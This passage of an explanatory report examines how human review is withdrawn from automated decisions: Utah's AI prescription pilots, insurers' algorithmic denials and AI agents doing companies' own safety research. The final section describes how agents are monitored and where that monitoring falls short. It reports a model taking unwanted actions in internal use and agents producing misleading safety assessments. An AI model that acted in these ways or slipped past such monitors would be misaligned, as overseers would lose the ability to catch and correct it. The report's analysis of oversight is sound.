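But the order binds only Waymo, so rivals can gain business without becoming any more careful. Land Line reports that Aurora was planning 200 more driverless trucks by the end of 2026 and 30,000 on US highways by 2030. Regulators also need to learn about failures, and the November incidents, one of which was filmed in front of the police, were unusually visible. California's updated rules call for broader data reporting and set standards for remote staff, according to Sierra Daily News. If a regulator required companies to report requests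 to remote staff and traffic violations along with their mileage, it could look for problems before videos of them spread.

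## Staged withdrawal of doctors' review for AI prescriptions in Utah

Utah tries to settle in advance what an AI system must achieve before doctors check less of its work, whereas California restricted Waymo after its cars had driven into construction zones. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can work with a licensing agency to waive particular rules for one company for up to 12 months. Under such agreements, the telehealth company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions and the start-up Nolla Health issues new ones for acne. Doctors approve every prescription at first, but if the AI meets the requirements, they eventually review only a sample.

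### Renewals for nearly 200 drugs

Doctronic signed its agreement in October 2025. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the company's AI to renew a clinician's prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may not start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The permitted drugs range from vitamins and antihistamines to antidepressants and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban.

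A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system compares the photo with pharmacy records and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug still works. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. A doctor takes over if the records conflict, the case looks complicated, or the patient or pharmacist asks for one. When the system refuses a renewal, the case therefore goes to a doctor, whereas an insurer's algorithm can help to deny treatment.

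Under the original schedule, doctors would review the first 250 patients' renewals before they went to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. After that, doctors would review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. Utah later tightened the first stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can move to the next stage, and the office must still approve the move.

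Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. If a doctor costs $150 an hour and spends two minutes on each case, reviewing every case costs $5 per renewal, which is more than the fee. Reviewing 5 to 10 per cent of cases would cost an average of 25 to 50 cents per renewal. The wage and the two minutes are guesses, but if they are roughly right, the company has a strong reason to want to reach the last stage.

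### New prescriptions for acne

Nolla's pilot began on 5 October 2026. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reported the company's claim that the pilot was a US first. Patients fill in a medical questionnaire and scan their faces with an app, which scores their acne and picks a treatment.

The app can choose from only eight medicines, all applied to the skin, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). It may not order pills, hormones or isotretinoin (Accutane), a powerful acne drug. It must also block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. The Utah office calls these rules "hard stops". Patients can reach a human doctor for free at any hour.

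| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctors approve in advance** | 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 100 patients |
| **Doctors review afterwards** | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| **Final stage** | 5–10% sample each month | Sample of at least 10% each month |
| **Agreement with doctors needed to advance** | No figure in the original agreement | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |
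| **Price** | $4 per renewal | About $5 a month, plus medicine |

Accounts of Nolla's schedule differ in some details. Becker's described a weekly sample in the final stage, while Utah's office requires one at least monthly. For the first stage, Becker's mentioned a single physician, but the office and a law firm's summary of the agreements, Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), both describe two physicians reviewing each prescription.

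### How much a clean record can prove

Suppose doctors find no serious errors in Nolla's first 100 prescriptions. If the true rate of serious errors were 3 per cent, the chance of finding none would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or just under 5 per cent. The doctors could be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3 per cent. When no serious errors are found, dividing three by the number of prescriptions reviewed gives a good approximation of this limit.

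| Prescriptions with no serious error | Upper limit on the error rate | Serious errors this would allow in 100,000 prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 (one Doctronic drug group, first stage) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 500 (Nolla, first two stages) | 0.6% | 600 |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's original first two stages) | 0.24% | 240 |

A system that never made a serious error would have the same clean record, so these figures are limits rather than estimates. The remaining uncertainty may be tolerable for acne creams. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, told the Los Angeles Times that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and patients can stop using a cream that irritates their skin.

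Blood thinners are different because a wrong renewal can contribute to a fatal bleed and a missed one to a stroke. After 250 renewals without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be one in 85. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 renewals without a serious error, 12 times the 250 Doctronic needs to move a drug group to the second stage.

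Grouping drugs could weaken the evidence further. The agreement's drug list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban and rivaroxaban. If Utah uses those classes as its groups, aspirin renewals could help end advance review for much more dangerous drugs. Utah's office says it demands more evidence as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to undo. Requiring a set number of cases for each high-risk drug would apply that principle better than using one number for every group.

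Utah holds Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, to a stricter standard. Its system must agree with doctors in over 98 per cent of its first 250 cases and over 99 per cent of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Nolla's 95 per cent threshold is easier to pass by luck. A system that agrees with doctors 93 per cent of the time in the long run has about a 29 per cent chance of reaching 95 per cent in its first 100 cases. Nolla says its system agreed with doctors in more than 96 per cent of internal tests (NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*), which is close to the threshold.

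Agreement is also an imperfect test because careless reviewing raises it. A doctor who approves everything agrees with the AI 100 per cent of the time, and the company then qualifies for less review. Having two doctors decide independently reduces this risk. If reviewers catch only half of all serious errors, 500 clean cases show only that the serious error rate is below about 1.2 per cent. Even an attentive reviewer may miss a symptom that the system never asked about.

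The reliability of the hard-stop test depends on how many patients the app should stop. If only five of the first 100 are pregnant, under age or otherwise unsuitable, and the app stops all five, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45 per cent. Testers could measure the miss rate much faster by giving the app hundreds of invented patients it should refuse. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says the company tested more than 10,000 cases before launch, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

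In the final stage, as with the invoices, a random sample can easily miss rare errors. If a system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes one serious error each month, doctors who read 10 per cent have about a 72 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the year's 12 errors. At 5 per cent, the bottom of Doctronic's range, the chance falls to 46 per cent. A monthly check amounts to partial supervision for acne creams, because doctors can still find a pattern of unsuitable prescriptions before it does much damage, but it is closer to unsupervised deployment for blood thinners, where a single error can be fatal.

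### Results so far

Utah has published little about outcomes. About three months after Doctronic's launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents from the company or the public. Doctronic rated the cases in which its AI and doctors disagreed as carrying no risk, minor risk or "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers found possible weaknesses to deliberate manipulation by users, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

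The update gives no count of prescriptions, so readers can't calculate an upper limit on the error rate from the absence of incidents. Doctors were still approving every renewal, so that absence reflects the combined performance of the AI and its reviewers. The office also lacked robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages.

Doctronic's own evidence comes from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2 per cent of the time. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, which did not test renewals. One founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Politico that the system is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but the study can't support that claim because it scored the AI by how often it matched doctors.

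Better figures may follow. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks companies to publish quarterly how often doctors disagree with the AI and how often doctors disagree with each other. Some disagreement is normal in medicine, so a 5 per cent rate of disagreement with the AI could be alarming or unremarkable, depending on how often doctors disagree among themselves.

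### Access and the doctors' objections

All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county, according to Doctronic's proposal, and patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need. Doctronic also says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If so, an AI that asks about side effects could be more thorough than current practice.

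Nolla makes a similar case for acne. It says that people in Utah wait an average of 61 days to see a dermatologist and that 11 counties don't have one (KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*). A visit usually costs $150 to $300, while the app costs about $5 a month and custom-mixed medicine about $50. Fadul argues that dermatologists could spend the time they save on melanoma.

These are good arguments for letting patients use the apps, but weaker ones for removing the doctors who check the prescriptions. A patient in a remote county can already use Doctronic while a doctor elsewhere approves her renewal, and a two-minute review takes much less of a doctor's time than an appointment. Removing advance review mainly saves the company money and the patient some waiting. The saving could still matter if the service grew until it ran short of reviewers.

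On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the example of a patient who comes in for a renewal and mentions a headache or a rash, which a clinician then has to judge as a possible side effect of the drug.

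The state refused a day later. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a doctor still reviewed every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. That was a fair answer about the first stage, but much of the board's concern applies to what happens once that review ends. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objected to the same change, warning that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

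The board is only advisory, but its protest had some effect. It now has a working group that meets regularly with Utah's AI office, and the state removed the sedative butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from Doctronic's list. Nolla met the board before receiving approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, still opposes AI that practises medicine alone. He says such systems should meet the same very high standards as people and doubts that they can.

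### Liability, federal law and ending a pilot

Utah has waived only its own administrative enforcement, so an injured patient can still sue. Companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or self-insure, and the state bars them from broadly disclaiming liability in their terms of use. By the earlier inequality, this should raise the share of harm they expect to bear.

Every prescription also carries a licensed physician's name, which the office presents as proof that somebody is accountable. But in Doctronic's agreement, the licensing division promises not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on AI renewals, if the clinician has no direct contact with the patient. Punishing doctors for decisions they never saw would be unfair, but this protection means their names provide less accountability than patients may assume. Michelle Mello, a health law professor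 at Stanford, told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet settled whether the company bears the responsibility a doctor normally would.

The state can end either pilot at any time and for any reason. Nolla must also report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours, and doctors then automatically go back to reviewing every prescription in advance. Doctronic's original agreement requires it to report harm it becomes aware of but includes no automatic return to full review. Either company may learn of an injury late, since a patient with a bad reaction will probably go to a hospital that has no reason to contact the app's maker.

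Federal regulators have mostly not intervened. In January, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took no public position on Doctronic's pilot and told Politico that the matter fell outside its remit. Lowell Schiller, the agency's former chief counsel, thought it might defer to the state or step in later. Utah cannot waive federal law on prescriptions or medical devices, as Holland & Knight points out, so the FDA could still decide that these systems need its authorisation. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would let an AI system count as a prescriber if both the state and the FDA had authorised it, according to MobiHealthNews' *Proposed legislation paves the way for AI to prescribe drugs*.

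Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, may affect the outcome through its payment rules. In July 2026 its administrators proposed a separate payment category for some clinical software and asked for comments on paying for AI-enabled care. Holland & Knight warns that a fee for each use could drive up use and spending without a clear link to better outcomes, because each extra use of the software costs almost nothing. A fixed fee would also make a doctor's review one of the few costs a company could still cut.

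### Doctors who no longer practise the task

Utah's safeguards depend on doctors remaining able to judge prescriptions after the AI has taken over most of them. A colonoscopy study gives some reason to doubt that they will. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor moves the camera. After the centres introduced it, whether doctors had its help depended on the date of the examination.

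The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done, also without AI, in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

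The doctors still did almost half of their later examinations without AI, yet they apparently became worse at those within three months. This looks more like a loss of attention than of knowledge, since people who expect a machine to point things out may search less carefully.

The study was observational and compared different patients in the two periods, so other explanations are possible. The centres also became much busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those done with AI, against 795 in the earlier one. Doctors may have found less because they were hurried. The study provides little evidence about trainees, who might never acquire the skill, and it measured how well doctors did the task alone, not how well they supervised an AI doing it.

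Reviewing a prescription is also a different skill from spotting a polyp. Utah's reviewers can keep treating patients elsewhere, so two small pilots are unlikely to weaken their judgement much. The risk would grow if AI renewals became normal across the state and young doctors rarely handled renewals themselves.

A sudden return to full review would then be difficult even if the doctors were still skilled. At two minutes each, 10,000 renewals a month take about 333 hours to review, while a 10 per cent sample takes about 33. A company that had staffed only for the sample would immediately need ten times as many reviewing hours, or would have to stop issuing most prescriptions until it had enough doctors. Utah could require companies to keep enough doctors on call for full review, and could test those doctors with planted errors, but both measures would use up some of the money that withdrawing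 review was supposed to save.

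## Brief human sign-off on automated insurance denials

The algorithms that US health insurers use to pick out claims for denial are mostly older and simpler than AI agents, and they only sort cases or make predictions. They are still relevant to supervising agents because a doctor was formally in charge of each denial, much as doctors are in charge of the first prescriptions in Utah's pilots. Journalists and patients' lawyers have obtained records of what some of the insurers' doctors did.

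### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per case

Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, adopted a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, more than a decade ago. It is essentially a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each illness. If a bill doesn't match the patient's diagnosis, the software flags it, and a doctor employed by Cigna as a medical director signs the denial. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal records, that these doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

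Reviewing 300,000 denials takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each and would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, the cost would rise from $15,000 to $3.75 million. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the two months, which at five minutes per claim would have been full-time work for more than 30 doctors.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews happen after treatment and so do not deny anyone care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews these cases. He defended the system as a cheap way to refuse claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and said this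 holds down health care costs for everyone.

Doctors could not have read the files in an average of 1.2 seconds, but that average doesn't measure how many of the denials were wrong. A good list could be right most of the time, but Cigna's was wrong about Nick van Terheyden, a physician. Cigna refused to cover his $350 blood test even though it had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. The second doctor had apparently consulted the records, so a longer review by the same company did not correct the error.

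### Why a cursory review pays

Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse screened the claim before a medical director reviewed it. Cigna therefore found it cheaper to pay many small claims without looking at them. The cost of review thus protected patients from some denials, until PxDx removed most of that cost.

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to deny 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million, or $135 per claim. If each denial had still cost $200 to process, the change would have lost money. But five minutes of a doctor's time at $150 an hour costs $12.50, so Cigna could have had a doctor spend five minutes on every file and kept about 90 per cent of the saving.

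The insurer had little financial reason to check PxDx denials, since it estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal one. If it wrongly refuses a $300 claim and everyone who appeals wins, the mistake costs it an average of $15. A $12.50 review would then pay for itself only if it prevented a wrongful denial in more than five cases out of six. For patients, who bear the rest of the loss, the review would be worth its cost if it did so in one case out of 24. Handling appeals also costs money, which gives the insurer somewhat more reason to check, but still far less than patients have to want the review.

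The doctors had their own reasons to hurry. Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard that showed how many PxDx cases each had handled.

### The dispute over nH Predict

UnitedHealth's nH Predict is used in decisions about care that patients still need, so a wrong decision can deprive them of that care as well as leave them with a bill. The tool comes from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. It compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital.

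Patients and their families sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to cut off coverage too early. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, the lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The newsletter also reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. A target like that would discourage staff from disagreeing with the software even if they had plenty of time.

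UnitedHealth Group says the tool has never denied anyone care. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, who may approve coverage but not refuse it. Only the company's roughly 122 medical directors can refuse it, after an individual review that does not rely on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan for a patient's discharge and to help set the next review date. Even on this account, the prediction could affect coverage, because an earlier review gives a doctor an earlier chance to end it.

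The complaint's best-known figure is a 90 per cent error rate, based on the share of appealed denials that were overturned. But the plaintiffs also claim that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal, according to CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*. If both numbers are right, appeals have corrected fewer than one denial in 500 and provide almost no information about the others. Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs also accuse UnitedHealth of approving any appeal that reaches a late stage, so that nobody can complete the process and go to court. If so, some reversals reflect legal tactics rather than medical errors.

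So far the courts have mainly decided what the plaintiffs may argue and what evidence they may see. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims continue because UnitedHealth had promised in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) then required the company to hand over records about the tool's design, the savings it expected and its internal AI review board. The order does not decide whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

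That order also cites a 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. NaviHealth took over the reviews and introduced the tool at the same time, so the tool may not have caused the increase. The higher rate also doesn't prove that the additional denials were wrong.

Neither case is close to trial. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action, and the court expects the case to be ready for trial in December 2027 (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In the California case against Cigna, a judge found that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial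 lawsuit*). The remaining plaintiffs asked on 30 October 2026 to represent three million Cigna members (Hoff, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, 2026). The two sides had agreed on a timetable that runs into March 2027 for arguments about that request alone (*Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026)).

### Laws that require a clinician

California already required insurers to investigate claims thoroughly and fairly when Cigna's doctors were signing denials in batches. SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, added more specific rules in January 2025. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may deny or delay care on grounds of medical necessity. An AI tool must use the patient's own history and may not rely solely on group data, and regulators can inspect it.

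A doctor who signed 50 denials in ten seconds would probably violate SB 1120, but the law sets no minimum time for a review, and a regulator would need the insurer's internal logs to discover the problem. State law also has limited authority over Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans use to get their Medicare benefits. For that reason, federal law took precedence over most of the claims against UnitedHealth.

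Medicare Advantage has similar rules, which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) published in April 2023 and applied from January 2024. Plans must consider each patient's circumstances, and a physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review a denial of medically necessary care. CMS guidance lets algorithms assist, but a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending coverage in a nursing facility. UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for advance approvals in May 2023, though they still use it during patients' stays. Patients who suspect a breach depend heavily on CMS to investigate, because they have little room to sue.

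### Medicare's experiment with paid reviewers

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, seldom required approval before treatment until January 2026, when CMS began WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a six-year pilot in six states. It covers 13 services that officials consider prone to fraud or misuse. One is skin substitutes, on which Medicare's spending rose by nearly 700 per cent in two years, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*.

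A technology company in each state uses AI to assess the requests. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* encourages automatic approval wherever possible, but a licensed clinician with relevant expertise must review every proposed denial and confirm that the request does not meet Medicare's existing criteria. The patient's doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician. However, according to a CMS fact sheet for doctors, the reviewing clinicians work for the technology companies.

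Those companies earn money when they refuse a request. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* bases the payment on Medicare's average spending on the service in that region, then applies a discount, the company's percentage and a quality adjustment. The digital rights group EFF puts the company's share at up to 20 per cent of the savings. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* puts it at up to 25 per cent, and reports that CMS's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

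At 20 per cent, ignoring the discount, a company earns $200 for refusing a $1,000 procedure and nothing for approving it. CMS counters that a company is paid only once per patient for each service, must bear the cost of every resubmission and loses the payment if an appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions and can remove a company that performs badly. But EFF, which sued for the pilot's records, found that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 per cent. Even after a 10 per cent cut, a company would earn more if careless reviewing increased its paid denials by more than about 11 per cent.

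Medicare has another way to pay for claim reviews, one that doesn't pay contractors more for denying claims. Its regular contractors also review some claims before payment, and CMS pays them for what the review costs, according to a Government Accountability Office decision in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026).

Early results are mixed. In Texas, about 62 per cent of requests received approval at first and 84 per cent after a physician's review (Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, citing The Washington Post). About 58 per cent of the requests not approved at first (22 of every 38) succeeded later, which would be unlikely if reviewers simply confirmed the software's recommendations. But it also means that most patients the system delayed were entitled to the treatment, at least in the pilot's first months in one state.

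Other states look worse in the records that EFF obtained. Two companies refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix in Washington state, refused more than it approved. CMS later ordered Virtix to submit a plan for correcting its delays. The target for an answer is 72 hours, but doctors in the University of Washington's medical system were waiting 15 to 20 days in April, according to Senator Cantwell's office. In Ohio, Innovaccer warned CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve everything in the meantime.

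Patients in the pilot states have received less of the care that WISeR covers. A research letter published in *JAMA* in October compared them with the rest of the country over the first six months. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent and the other services by 19.5 per cent. Hannah Neprash, one of the two researchers, said they could not yet tell whether the care patients missed was wasteful or necessary. CMS still plans to add more services, and Senate Democrats tried to end the pilot but lost in a party-line vote (TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*).

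### How to detect nominal review

Denials under both PxDx and WISeR carry a clinician's name, so the name can't show which patients got a real review. Regulators could use four kinds of evidence to find out, but each can mislead.

| Evidence | Warning sign | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Seconds spent on a file that takes minutes to read | A reviewer can leave a file open without reading it |
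| Reversal rate: how often reviewers overrule the software | Close to zero | Accurate software also leads to few reversals |
| Planted errors | Reviewers deny test claims that deserve payment | Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests |
| Appeal outcomes | Patients win most appeals | Few patients appeal, and often those with the strongest cases |

Review time is the easiest evidence to collect, and for PxDx it is nearly conclusive. When reviewers spend a plausible few minutes on each claim, planted errors are more useful than timing. Each month, an auditor could add 50 invented claims that meet every criterion but carry the software's recommendation to deny. At five minutes each, they would add about four hours of work. If the reviewers denied all 50, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that they catch no more than about 6 per cent of similar mistakes. Anthropic's test of approval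 prompts shows that this method works on people who review AI. CMS's public descriptions of the WISeR audits mention checks against coverage criteria but no planted cases.

Appeals are a weak guide to how many denials are wrong, because most denials are never appealed. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Medicare Advantage plans denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of these denials and won more than 80 per cent of the time. If each reversal corrected a mistake, at least 10 per cent of all denials were wrong, but the share could be as high as about 98 per cent, since the denials nobody appealed may also have been wrong.

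Independent doctors could narrow that range by reviewing 400 randomly chosen denials, whether or not they were appealed. Their estimate would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. At half an hour per case and $150 an hour, the review would cost $30,000. CMS could then cut each WISeR company's payments in proportion to its error rate, so that a wrongful denial would cost the company money even if the patient gave up.

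## AI companies' use of agents in their own research

AI companies give agents a growing share of their safety research, even though researchers often can't check whether its conclusions are right. An independent doctor can reopen a denied insurance claim and judge whether the insurer was wrong, but the only sure way to learn whether a new model is dangerous would be to release it and see what happens. At Anthropic, agents run experiments, prepare training data, carry out safety audits, and write and review code, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

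The stakes in AI research are high. If an agent botches a safety test, the company may release a dangerous model to millions of people who had no say in the decision. The mistake can also affect later models, because companies use each model to help build the next. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has warned that rare cases of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended, could compound until people lose control.

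If each new model has a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous and passing its safety review anyway, the chance of at least one such failure over ten models is about 18 per cent (1 − 0.98^10). Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* At that pace, ten models would take little more than a year.

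AI companies usually use new models on their own projects before selling them. During this internal deployment, outsiders may not know that the model exists. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control before restoring limited access. Supervision worked in that case, but only after the model had taken unwanted actions.

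### How much of the work agents do

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Anthropic took that number from internal records for its stock market filing. It doesn't define a contribution in the filing, so one could be a single line or a whole set of changes. It also doesn't say how much of the code went into use without human edits.

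The filing also reports that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, which is more relevant to supervision. If an engineer in 2024 spent the whole day writing code, and reading code takes a tenth as long as writing it, then reading 45 times as much code would take four and a half working days for each day's output. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work, but they can't be reading all of it closely.

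The second figure, which covers research as well as code, is Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic had its own models rate internal work records, including Slack messages, on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale as running from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where no person takes part. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The models rated over 90 per cent of the work at AL3 or above, and none at AL5.

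The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads doesn't measure its share of the decisions. Claude could lead a quarter of the research while people still chose every project, or it could lead much less and make the few most important choices.

METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from August to October to examine the effect on the company's pace. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with much uncertainty. In informal polls, employees guessed that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, which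 METR treated as very weak evidence.

About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and they made over a billion decisions that month. If people had spent ten seconds approving each one, it would have taken more than 17,000 full-time staff, and Anthropic had 5,300 employees. Human approval of every action is therefore impractical at this scale, even where a person could judge the action correctly.

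Software does most of the checking instead. A monitor screens every action before it runs. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 over the month. A second system looks for problems afterwards and sends about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases reach a person.

Anthropic has enough staff to review more cases. If each case took an hour to read, 50 a week would take little more than one full-time employee, and 500 would take about 13. People see only the cases that the software ranked highest, which reveal little about what it misses. Reviewers could learn more about that by reading a random sample of the transcripts that the software had passed. If they read 300 and found no serious problem, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of all passed transcripts contained one they could recognise.

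### Why people miss errors in safety research

Safety makes up a larger share of the research done by Anthropic's AI agents than of the company's AI research overall. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 12 per cent of the computing power used for research done by agents, compared with about 6 per cent of the computing power used for all AI research. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* describes these figures as conservative, because Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work.

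In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute explain why such research is hard to check. They argue that agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no agent was trying to sabotage it.

Their argument starts with the assessment, which is an estimate of how likely the next model is to be pursuing a hidden goal. Some of the work behind it is easy to check, such as a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment. Other parts have no clear criteria for success, and people tend to judge them badly. For instance, a researcher may have to decide how much a model's honesty in a laboratory test reveals about its behaviour in the world. Physicists corrected many such misjudgements through repeated experiments, but a company that misjudges a model may deploy it before anyone finds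 the mistake.

Human researchers make these errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to spot, partly because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Mitchell and colleagues also worry about this kind of training. Agents also make mistakes that a person would not. An agent might, for example, name a test file in a way that reveals its purpose to the model under test, and a reviewer may not think to check for that. The volume of research also makes errors harder to spot because reviewers have to read faster.

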